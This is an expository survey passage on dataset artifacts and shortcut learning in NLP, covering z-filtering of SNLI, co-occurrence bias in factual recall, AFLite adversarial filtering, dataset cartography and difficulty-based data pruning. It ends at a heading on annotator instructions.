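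The hypothesis-only prediction can cover cues that nobody has listed, because the BERT model may learn any regularity in the hypotheses. In SNLI it is by far the strongest feature, with a z above 420 for each label. The next strongest is a word overlap above 80%, with a z of 123 for entailment. Wu and colleagues call all their features task-independent, but this is doubtful for overlap, which Joshi and colleagues class as a feature that the answer can depend on.

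### What the filter removes and what it leaves

Z-filtering kept only 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training pairs. BERT trained on those pairs scored 80.5% on SNLI-hard, about the same as BERT trained on all of SNLI (80.3%), but its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.5% to 84.9%. The loss of data may have cancelled out a benefit from weaker artifacts. Training on a random sample of 127,000 pairs would have helped separate the two effects, but Wu and colleagues did not include this comparison. Their improvements on SNLI-hard came from training sets that also included machine-generated pairs.

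One of these versions combined the filtered SNLI with filtered synthetic pairs, 928,000 in all. Its highest z-statistic was 17.5, compared with 436 in SNLI. That is still well above the threshold of 5 that Gardner and colleagues used, but how well a feature with a given z predicts the label depends on how common the feature is. The hypothesis-only model's prediction of contradiction has a z of 16.9. If the model makes this prediction for about a third of the pairs, it is right about 34.8% of the time, barely better than chance. A phrase that occurs only 143 times, always in contradictions, has the same z, so z-filtering can leave a rare cue fully intact even when it makes a common one almost useless.

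The filter can also start from a seed dataset instead of an empty one. It keeps every seed example and uses the seed's statistics to judge new ones. With SNLI as the seed, it would at first reject any new contradiction with "nobody", but accept entailments and neutral pairs with that word if they had no other listed feature. This version repairs a dataset by adding to it, so it needs suitable new examples. For example, it would take 3,568 new pairs with the other labels to reduce contradictions to a third of the uses of "nobody is", twice the phrase's 1,784 uses in SNLI.

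Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text generator, on SNLI and used it to write new sentence pairs. Without further guidance, about 85% of its output failed the z-filter, compared with 77% of SNLI itself. The generator had evidently learned the annotators' artifacts, and adding its pairs unfiltered would have strengthened them. Because so much of the output was unusable, the team then trained the generator to avoid the listed features.

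### Facts and their frequent companions

Language models can also take shortcuts when they recall facts. Researchers often write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital, Ottawa. A model counts as knowing this fact if it completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". But it can also ignore the word "capital" and complete the sentence with whatever name appears most often with "Canada" in its training data.

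Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with hypothetical counts. Suppose that the training text mentions Canada together with Toronto 246 times, with Ottawa 19 times and with London 8 times. A model that relies on these counts will answer "Toronto". Kang and Choi call this preference co-occurrence bias, and measure the strength of an association with a conditional probability:

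P(object | subject) = documents that mention both / documents that mention the subject

If 300 documents mentioned Canada, for example, the score would be 0.82 for Toronto and 0.06 for Ottawa.

The researchers tested four open models, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They could count the co-occurrences because all four models were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. The test facts covered 41 relations, such as birthplace, employer and official language. When the choice was limited to objects that fit the relation, always picking the one that co-occurred most often with the subject gave the right answer for about 60% of the facts, and GPT-J did no better. This shortcut usually works, which helps explain why models would learn it.

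Kang and Choi then looked at the questions that GPT-J got wrong, and checked whether its answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. For instance, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 co-occurrences) instead of Nokia (1,744). The table groups the failures by how often the right answer accompanies the subject:

| Average score of the right answer | Average score of GPT-J's answer | Failures in which GPT-J's answer was the more frequent companion |
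|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 0.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% |
| All failures: 0.46 | 0.35 | 38% |

The 95% figure for the rarest facts is less striking than it looks, because when the right answer appears in only 1% of the subject's documents, many plausible wrong answers will be more common. The average scores are better evidence, since even for these facts GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average. Co-occurrence with the subject does not explain the other 62% of all failures, in which the wrong answer appeared with the subject no more often than the right one.

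These findings are correlational. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the causal effect of co-occurrence without retraining any model. For the same subject and prompt, they compared the object that appears most often with the subject to the runner-up, adjusting for how often each pair occurs. They also included prompts for which the most frequent object is probably wrong, such as "was sold to" in place of "is a product of". Being the most frequent object raised the chance that BERT would choose it by 18.5 percentage points in the smaller version and 19.8 in the larger. Having seen the exact sentence in training raised it by only 3 to 4 points. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the counts and the predictions, which nobody can check from the data alone.

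Elazar and colleagues accept that a model may use such associations as defaults for facts missing from its training text, for example by predicting from Enrico Fermi's Italian name that he was born in Rome. They object to this when the training text does contain the fact.

### The bias in newer models

Larger models recall more facts, but Kang and Choi found the same dependence on co-occurrence in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models' training data is unpublished, so Kang and Choi used counts from the Pile instead.

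Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) extend the finding to newer systems in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The more often the names in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated an answer over ten attempts. Some of that confidence may be justified, since a name that often appears with the one in the question is often the correct answer. But in two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, methods for telling wrong answers from right ones became less accurate as co-occurrence rose, and most did barely better than chance on the strongest associations.

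Wang and colleagues built a correlation into the biographies of 20,000 invented people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ increased, models recalled fewer facts about the people in their training data. Models trained to say "I don't know" about people outside that data also did so less often. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant to these effects than models with 100 million.

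Two papers study related effects. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examines 22 models on multiple-choice questions, with popularity scores from Wikipedia. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which uneven frequencies in pretraining text lead to shortcut answers.

### Filtering the facts

Kang and Choi tried to weaken the bias by fine-tuning GPT-J on a filtered set of facts. If the correct object is usually the one that co-occurs most often with the subject, fine-tuning reinforces the shortcut. They therefore scored every training fact by P(object | subject) and removed the highest-scoring 10%, 30% or 50% within each relation. A single ranking across all relations could have removed nearly all the facts of a strongly biased relation. For comparison, they removed the same share of facts at random.

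They first tested the fine-tuned models on the original training set, including the facts that the filter had removed. When half of the facts were removed, the model trained with the co-occurrence filter recalled more rare facts than the model trained with random filtering, but fewer frequent ones. Stronger filtering made recall of frequent facts much worse and improved recall of rare ones only slightly. The two models did about equally well at every level of co-occurrence on test facts, which neither had seen in fine-tuning.

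Memorisation alone could produce this pattern. Random removal deletes about half of the rare facts, whereas the filter keeps most or all of them, so the filtered model had more rare facts and fewer frequent ones to memorise. If it had learned to rely less on frequent co-occurrence in general, its answers to rare test questions should have improved too.

The effect did not carry over partly because GPT-J had already learned the association between Canada and Toronto from the Pile, which the filter left untouched. The full fine-tuning set also had only 20,662 facts, too few to change much of what a model has learned from 800 gigabytes of text. Associations from the Pile also interfered with fine-tuning. Even without filtering, models had trouble memorising facts whose subject and object rarely co-occur in the Pile.

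Facts also give a model less to generalise than sentence pairs do. In natural language inference, a model that can no longer use its shortcut can learn to compare the hypothesis with the premise, and that skill works on new pairs. But knowing that the capital of Canada is Ottawa does not help a model work out the capital of Australia. As Kang and Choi note, a model may be unable to infer one fact from others, so it needs to have memorised each one. Fine-tuning could at most teach a model to choose an answer it learned in pretraining over a word that frequently co-occurs with the subject, and this experiment gives no sign that it did.

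### Changing the pretraining text

If models acquire the associations in pretraining, the pretraining text seems the right place to intervene, but doing so is expensive. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues took certain factual questions and deleted every document in which a question's key terms appeared together. This removed 30% of the dataset. They then trained a new model from scratch.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, found a method that needs less computation. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training text in its original order, along with copies of the model saved at different stages of training. For each test, they picked facts that the model had learned during a short stretch of training. They returned to the copy saved before that stretch, replaced the documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact with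 unrelated ones, nearly always of the same length, and repeated the training. They did this at two early stages for each of two model sizes, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and ran every version five times because even identical runs give slightly different results.

Removing the co-occurrences changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents and lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always names the relation's most common object. When the team replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, 17% to 44% of the total, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

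The opposite intervention also worked in part. Moving documents with co-occurrences to an earlier stage helped the models learn more of the chosen facts early, but not all of them. Co-occurrence therefore helps a model learn a fact but is not the only source of it. The model may have learned part of the fact from earlier batches, or by connecting documents that each mention only one of the two names. The experiments cover short stretches of early training, so they do not show what a model would know if the co-occurrences were missing throughout.

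Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* after removing sentences from the data for a much longer training run. They tested whether a model trained on English can use its knowledge in Persian. They continued training an English model on about 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Persian, after filtering out sentences related to 500 chosen facts. Deleting sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact removed only 0.6% of the text, and the model could still learn something about the facts from what remained. A stricter version deleted every sentence that mentions the subject. To separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing text, the team also made a version that removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence about the chosen subjects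 and objects.

Under the strictest conditions, most of the facts the model could recall in English did not transfer to Persian. When the wrong answers were random, a model could also take a shortcut by picking an Iranian city for anyone with a Persian name, and apparent transfer was much higher than when all the options came from the same region.

These experiments removed co-occurrences of the right answer to see whether the model would lose the fact. To stop a model from answering "Toronto", developers would instead have to remove text that mentions Canada and Toronto together. Most of that text is presumably true, and the model needs it to answer other questions. A pair of names is a poor target for deletion because it can be a misleading cue for one relation and good evidence for another.

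Some associations can be changed without removing whole documents. Nadkarni and colleagues identified professions that OLMo 2 linked to one gender and, in documents mentioning them, replaced the pronouns of the stereotypical gender with those of the other. This changed only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. The retrained models relied less on the stereotype when resolving which of two people in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The method is crude because it changes pronouns whether or not they refer to the person with that profession, and it will make some documents wrong about the people they describe. It is easier to justify for gender and professions, where developers may want no default, than for Canada and Toronto.

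### Stating a fact without direct co-occurrence

Another option is to keep the fact but reword it so that the shortcut fails. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) compares two ways of telling a model that Paris is the capital of France. Narrative text states the fact directly. Referencing text first assigns a colour to each of several cities, with green for Paris, and then gives green as the colour of France's capital. Because London and Rome appear in the same passage, the model cannot identify the capital just by which city appears with France.

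The researchers invented 20 countries, each with a capital, and gave each capital an animal for which it is famous. One country is Andoria, whose capital Copperton is known for its lions. No model could have met these facts before. They wrote each fact in both styles, using ten different templates for the narrative version, and fine-tuned separate copies of several models on each. These are the scores of LLaMA 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

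| Task | Example | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two steps | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

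The narrative version did much worse on tasks that require the model to use the fact in a new way, a difference that direct questions alone would not have shown. Gemma 7B and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 showed the same pattern, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the probability the models gave "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Models trained on narrative text gave it nearly the same probability in both cases, whereas models trained on referencing text gave it different probabilities. The narrative result is what one would expect if those models had learned only which words go together.

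The advantage was smaller but still clear on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. After training on referencing text, LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 74.6% of questions that combine several facts, compared with 61.3% after training on ordinary statements. Accuracy on simple questions was again almost the same (97.8% and 98.5%).

Referencing text may weaken co-occurrence without removing it. The right city has to appear in every passage about its country, so if the other cities vary from passage to passage, the right one will still appear with the country most often. Unlike plain statements, the passages also require a model to connect two sentences, which could account for part of the gain.

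Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in fine-tuning, with templates and a list of known facts. Applying it to ordinary text would mean finding the facts in each document and rewriting them, perhaps with another language model.

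## Filtering out examples that a simple model finds easy

Z-filtering can act on a cue only if someone has thought to list it as a feature. To filter without such a list, developers train a simple classifier on part of a dataset, test it on the rest and delete the examples it gets right, assuming that such easy examples probably contain a giveaway. But an example can also be easy because it is a clear and typical case of the task, and a correct prediction doesn't show which reason applies.

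### Adversarial filtering

The approach began with *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video, such as what a woman does after she sits down at a piano. The right ending usually came from the video's real caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question. Machine-written text has a recognisable style, so a classifier might pick out the real ending without understanding the scene. To prevent this, the researchers trained a classifier on a random 80% of the questions, giving it only stylistic information such as length, common words and how predictable the wording was. In the other 20%, they looked for wrong endings that the classifier rated below the real one and replaced up to two per question with candidates it rated higher. They repeated this process, which they call adversarial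 filtering, with a new random split each time, and the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. After crowd workers had checked the endings, people could answer 88% of the questions correctly, while the models of the time stayed below 60%.

This procedure needs a large supply of spare wrong answers, and it retrains the classifier in every round, which takes a lot of compute with a large model. It also cannot repair an existing dataset such as SNLI, where each example has one fixed hypothesis and one label.

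### AFLite step by step

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, only deletes examples, so it works on any labelled dataset. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it for a set of pronoun puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tested it on SNLI and other datasets. For SNLI, the steps are:

1. Fine-tune a warm-up model, such as RoBERTa-large, on a random 10% of the training set, then discard that 10%.
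2. Run every remaining example through the model and save the numbers from its last layer before the output. These numbers are the example's embedding, and they stay fixed from here on.
3. Split the examples at random into a training part of fixed size and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier, which can only weight and add up the numbers in the embedding, and let it predict the held-out labels. Do this 64 times.
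4. Give each example a predictability score: the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
5. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, as long as those scores reach a threshold τ.
6. Go back to step 3 with what is left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

In the strictest version for SNLI, each training part had 50,000 examples, k was 10,000 and τ was 0.75.

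One pair that AFLite removed has the premise "The dog is catching a treat" and the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat", labelled as a contradiction. It contains two of SNLI's known artifacts, "cat" and "not". About 495,000 examples remain after the warm-up, so in the first round a given pair falls into the held-out part of about 58 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers label this pair correctly 55 times, its score is 55/58, or 0.95. This is above the threshold, but AFLite removes the pair in this round only if its score is also among the 10,000 highest. A pair with 40 correct predictions scores 0.69, which is below the threshold, so it stays in the dataset for this round.

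Scores change from round to round because the classifiers train on whatever is left. Once most contradictions with "not" are gone, the word predicts that label less reliably, and the surviving pairs may drop below the threshold. The repeated rounds leave a dataset that is harder for RoBERTa, which scored 62.6% after the full procedure and 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of examples in a single pass with a single model.

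The theory behind AFLite defines the bias of a dataset S, for a given set of embeddings, as the accuracy that such classifiers can be expected to reach on held-out examples. This equals the average predictability score:

bias(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ s(i)

Here |S| is the number of examples and s(i) is the expected score of example i. An ideal filter would find the subset of a given size with the lowest bias, but there are far too many subsets to search. AFLite instead removes the examples with the largest terms in the sum, recalculates the scores and repeats.

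Le Bras and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They placed points of two classes in concentric circles, which no linear classifier can separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that reveal the class. With the classes far apart, filtering removed this cue and left the task mostly solvable. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance, while a more flexible classifier, which can learn circles, went from 97.0% to 90.7%.

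This success depends on a setup in which a linear classifier can use the cue but can't do the task. It is doubtful that this holds on SNLI, because the warm-up model has already trained on about 50,000 sentence pairs and the filter uses the same layer from which the model computes its answer. A linear classifier on top of that layer is close to RoBERTa itself, so it can use what RoBERTa has learned about inference as well as its shortcuts.

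### The construction of WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues designed AFLite for pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. Each is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Experts had written only 273 such problems, and language models already solved about 90% of them in one version of the test.

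To get more examples, the team paid crowd workers to write 38,000 pairs of sentences. Every worker had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which made the topics much more varied. Three other workers checked each sentence, and 53,000 of the 77,000 sentences passed. The researchers used 6,000 of these to train the warm-up model, and AFLite cut the remaining 47,000 to 12,282.

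AFLite deleted a problem about a monkey that loves playing with balls but ignores blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can solve it by matching a positive word with the object described positively. No single word reveals the answer, so a filter based on word counts would miss the pattern. The team also measured the distance between the embeddings of problems with different answers. AFLite reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12, while a filter based on pointwise mutual information reduced it only to 2.42. But this comparison favours AFLite, because the measure uses the same embeddings as AFLite does.

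It is also debatable whether the monkey problem contains a spurious cue, because animals tend to play with things that excite them, and this is the sort of common sense the puzzles are meant to test. AFLite also often deleted only one sentence of a pair, and about a third of the final problems have no partner. These problems lack the balance of a full pair, in which all the shared words occur equally often with both answers.

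### Effects on other tests

The main experiment on SNLI used a milder filter, which reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the full set, on the filtered set and on a random subset of the same size. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs that are not entailments, by the rule of thumb that each group is designed to defeat, averaged over five runs:

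| Training data | Any words from the premise | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random third | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| AFLite third | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The random subset did worst throughout, so the gain does not come from training on less data. The results for complete clauses are uncertain, with a standard deviation of 15.2 points across the five runs on filtered data. Two of the three filtered scores are still below the 50% expected from guessing.

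The higher score on HANS may come from removing the pairs that AFLite deletes. These have more word overlap than the ones it keeps, and they include entailments such as "A man smiles" for a premise about a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand. Thousands of pairs like this teach a model that overlap means entailment. But the higher score could also come from a change in the mix of labels. The filtered set has many more neutral pairs than contradictions, and HANS counts both labels as "not entailment". A model that had merely become less inclined to answer "entailment" would also score higher on the HANS non-entailments. Accuracy on the true entailments in HANS would help to settle this, but Le Bras and colleagues report results only for the non-entailments.

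The filter made little difference on the other tests. One is a set of handwritten diagnostic examples sorted by the skill they require. The filtered model scored about a point higher than the fully trained one on logic (58.7% against 57.8%) and word meaning (66.5% against 65.7%), but lower on sentences that depend on who did what to whom (69.9% against 72.6%). On questions that require world knowledge, it beat the fully trained model by 53.9% to 51.8%, but the model trained on the random subset scored highest, at 56.4%. The filtered model scored slightly lower than the fully trained one on tests with irrelevant additions (72.0% against 73.5%) and typing errors (79.5% against 79.8%).

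The results on ANLI, whose annotators tried to fool strong models, were better. The researchers fine-tuned the SNLI models further on each of ANLI's three rounds. Starting from a model trained on the filtered data raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, but only from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. These figures come from single runs.

The same method worked less well on images. A classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, a large photo collection, correctly classified 10.4% of a set of unusually difficult photos. A classifier trained on a random 40% got 8.5% right, and one trained on the full collection got 20.6%, about twice the filtered result. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that language models can do without much of the labelled data because they have already learned so much from general text.

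### Filtered benchmarks and stronger models

AFLite can also make a test harder. To do this, Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and test pairs of SNLI more strictly, and compared filters based on three models. ESIM is the oldest and weakest of the three.

| Model behind the filter | Training pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 550,000 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
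| ESIM | 138,000 | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains little of this, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs. The filter also largely worked as intended. The score of a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%.

AFLite removes the examples that a classifier built on RoBERTa gets right, so RoBERTa is bound to do badly on the rest. Its fall in accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6% therefore doesn't show that it had solved 30% of SNLI through shortcuts. Human accuracy is a better check, and the human error rate nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%. Since people don't depend on SNLI's word statistics, this rise suggests that the filter also removed plainly correct examples and left a larger share of pairs on which annotators disagree.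 Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may delete examples that are genuinely easy.

The table also shows how much the result depends on the model behind the filter. The stronger that model is, the more the filter removes, and the harder the rest becomes for everyone. A dataset that defeats today's filter may therefore be easy for a model that arrives later, and this happened several times. Schwartz and Stanovsky, who object to complete balancing, collected scores for six datasets whose makers used adversarial filtering or something similar. The scores are percentages, except for DROP, where answers can earn partial credit:

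| Dataset | Task | First models | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | What happens next | 59 | 86 |
| HellaSwag | A harder successor to SWAG | 47 | 93 |
| ReCoRD | Reading comprehension | 47 | 94 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 47 | 88 |
| αNLI | Choosing the likelier explanation | 69 | 92 |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun puzzles | 79 | 90 |

Most of these gains took only a year or two. BERT reached 86% on SWAG in the year the dataset appeared, close to the human score of 88%. The filter had only ensured that a few stylistic classifiers would fail, so other models could still do well.

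Schwartz and Stanovsky call this an arms race, in which larger models exploit ever fainter correlations and dataset makers respond with more aggressive filters. The scores alone don't favor that explanation over a simpler one, that the newer models were better at the tasks. Their objection to complete balancing is stronger when applied to filtering. If the model behind the filter can do the task, the filter deletes every example from which another model could learn it. Much of what remains would presumably be mislabeled examples and unanswerable questions.

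### Dataset cartography

A predictability score puts examples on a single scale from hard to easy. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta and colleagues use two scales and get them from an ordinary training run. Training usually passes over the whole dataset several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After every epoch, they record the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label. The average of these probabilities is the model's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Here are three invented examples over five epochs:

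| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.26 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Hard |

"Ambiguous" describes how the model's opinion moves during training. The sentences themselves may be perfectly clear.

Models trained on only the most ambiguous third of a dataset did better on out-of-distribution tests than models trained on all of it or on AFLite's selection. This suggests that the examples AFLite scores lowest are not the most useful ones. AFLite keeps every example its classifiers get wrong, including those they get wrong every time, which cartography can exclude.

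Gardner and colleagues checked whether the ambiguous examples also contain fewer artifacts. They took the ambiguous part of SNLI, balanced its labels and calculated the z-statistic of every word. They did the same for a random sample of equal size, because shrinking a dataset lowers its z-statistics anyway. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words above the threshold than the random ones. The difference affected common words with slightly uneven labels as well as giveaways like "nobody", even though no one had specified which words the selection method should target.

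That is the best evidence that easy examples in SNLI contain more than their share of artifacts. But it concerns averages, and Gardner and colleagues are uneasy about deleting a whole example because of one feature. For instance, the word "nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions, so a filter that removes its easy uses leaves hardly any others. A model trained on the filtered data doesn't learn the shortcut, but it learns little else about the word from the labelled examples.

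### Easy examples that help and hard examples that are wrong

Easy examples are useful when the training set is small. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept shrinking the ambiguous subset, training eventually failed altogether, but adding some easy examples fixed this. Models seem to learn the basics of a task from easy examples, which difficult ones can then refine. A filter that deletes the easiest examples first will eventually remove the ones a model needs to learn those basics. A mild form of the same problem may explain why the random subset gave better results on world knowledge in Le Bras and colleagues' tests.

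Hard examples are often mislabelled. A classifier that has learned the task will keep giving the right answer to a mislabelled example, and the filter will count each right answer as an error. Swayamdipta and colleagues had people check examples that their method flagged as probable labelling mistakes. Of these, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI were mislabelled or unclear.

Le Bras and colleagues print examples of the pairs that AFLite keeps, and some of them raise the same doubt. One has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". Its label is neutral, though many readers would call it an entailment. In another, a player kicks a soccer ball towards the goal, and the hypothesis says that a player is passing the ball. The label is contradiction, which is defensible at best. Other pairs are excellent, such as one about people who throw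 tomatoes at each other and are "having a food fight". All of these pairs are hard for the classifiers, and the score does not show which are mislabeled.

An example's difficulty also depends on the model. According to *Dataset Cartography*, an example can be ambiguous for one model and easy or hard for another. A published filtered dataset therefore reflects the weaknesses of the model that filtered it.

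### Difficulty scores in data pruning

Outside the work on artifacts, developers rank examples by difficulty to save computing time. In data pruning, or coreset selection, they train on a small part of the data and try to lose as little accuracy as possible. Many of these methods are similar to AFLite in that they keep the hardest examples, because easy ones seem redundant. Researchers have recently studied how such pruning affects spurious correlations.

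Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, compared several methods on eight image datasets and two text datasets. One of the difficulty scores they tested, EL2N, is the distance between a model's predicted probabilities p and the correct answer y, written as 1 for the right label and 0 for the others:

EL2N = √( Σ (p − y)² )

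With three labels, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.07 and 0.03 produces a score of 0.13. If it gives the right label only 0.10 and the others 0.80 and 0.10, the score is 1.21. The researchers kept 40% of each dataset in various ways, trained a new model on it and measured worst-group accuracy, using groups based on label and suspect feature. These are the results for the two text datasets, with BERT:

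| Examples kept (40%) | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.5% | 77.4% |
| Random, with groups as equal as possible | 57.6% | 72.0% |
| Hardest | 46.0% | 63.0% |
| Closest to the median difficulty | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Spread over all levels of difficulty | 65.6% | 51.7% |
| Easiest | 46.0% | 43.2% |

On both text datasets, keeping the hardest examples was about 14 points worse than choosing at random. On the eight image datasets, it was better than choosing at random on six and worse on only one. The study's general advice to prefer difficult examples is therefore based mainly on the image results.

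In CivilComments, the toxicity dataset, the link between the label and the suspect feature was weaker among the hardest 40% of examples than in a random 40%. Surprisingly, the model trained on the hardest examples was still less robust. Dharmasiri and colleagues found a possible reason in two of the image datasets. They built training sets with identical numbers from each group and varied only the difficulty of the examples within the groups. Models trained on the hardest examples did no better than those trained on random ones, and often did worse. Wrong labels may be part of the explanation, since EL2N is known to give mislabeled examples high scores.

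Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) report in *DROP* that existing pruning algorithms can also harm particular classes by producing classifiers that are heavily biased toward some classes over others.

### Separating the shortcut from the task

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results, so far tested only on images. They argue that the usual difficulty scores mostly measure whether an example has the spurious feature. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photos of land or water, and 95% of the birds in the training set have the matching background. Models learn the background first because it is simpler, so a common-looking bird on a mismatched background counts as hard, and an odd-looking bird on a matching background counts as easy.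 When the researchers removed the backgrounds and retrained the model, the EL2N scores of the same birds changed considerably.

They also prove a version of this for an idealised neural network with two classes. Let α be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Let βs be the strength of that feature and βc the strength of the feature that really determines the label. If

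βs × (2α − 1) > βc

then there is a period early in training when every example with the usual combination has an expected loss below log 2, the loss of a coin toss, and every exception has one above it. How difficult the example really is makes no difference to which side it falls on. With α at 0.95, the spurious feature only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the real one. With α at 0.6, it has to be five times as strong. The theorem thus supports the premise that easy means biased, but mainly for strong correlations like "nobody" in SNLI. It promises much less for the many common words whose labels are only slightly uneven.

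Fazla and Hashemi calculate two scores for each example. They first train a model meant to learn only the shortcut, by giving more weight to examples it already finds easy. They then use this model to steer a second one away from the shortcut, much as in product-of-experts. An example's average loss under the first model measures how hard it is to solve with the shortcut, and its loss under the second measures how hard the rest of the example is. The filter keeps examples on which the shortcut fails. If there is room, it adds examples on which the shortcut works, choosing them by the second score.

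With 10% of the training data, the two-score method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.1% for the hardest examples by EL2N and 62.2% for a random choice. On MetaShift, another image dataset, the hardest examples did far worse than random ones (35.2% against 66.0%), while the two-score method reached 79.4%.

When the budget is large enough, the method prefers shortcut examples that are otherwise easy and drops those that are otherwise hard. This seems the opposite of AFLite's approach, but it agrees with Mulchandani and Kim (2025), who found in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that models learn a spurious correlation mainly from a few key examples. Their illustration, also from images, is of cows that usually stand on green backgrounds. A model can learn from the cow if it is plainly visible, but if the cow is hard to make out, the green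 background is the easiest way to get the label right, and the example pushes the model towards the shortcut. AFLite's single score is high for both photos as long as the background predicts the label, so it would delete the useful photo along with the harmful one.

Applying this to text is not straightforward. With images, researchers can cut a bird out of its background and check whether the two scores measure what they should. But the word "not" in a hypothesis is both an artifact and part of the meaning, so there may be no clean way to remove the shortcut while keeping the task intact.

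## Instructions and feedback for annotators

Filters can only select from existing examples, so they can't add missing ones, such as contradictions without negation. Dataset creators can step in earlier by changing what annotators read before they write, what they have to write and what feedback they get.

A typical writing task starts with a page of instructions, with a short description of the task and some worked examples. Annotators then receive a passage, write several questions or hypotheses about it and earn a fixed sum for each batch. Other workers check the results, often by answering the questions themselves, and the creators discard items on which people disagree.

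Bias can enter at every step before the answers are checked. Annotators may borrow wording from the examples in the instructions, take their topic from the passage, write whatever is quickest because they are paid a fixed fee, or follow their own writing habits. The check catches little of this because it tests only whether each answer is right.

### Patterns copied from the instructions

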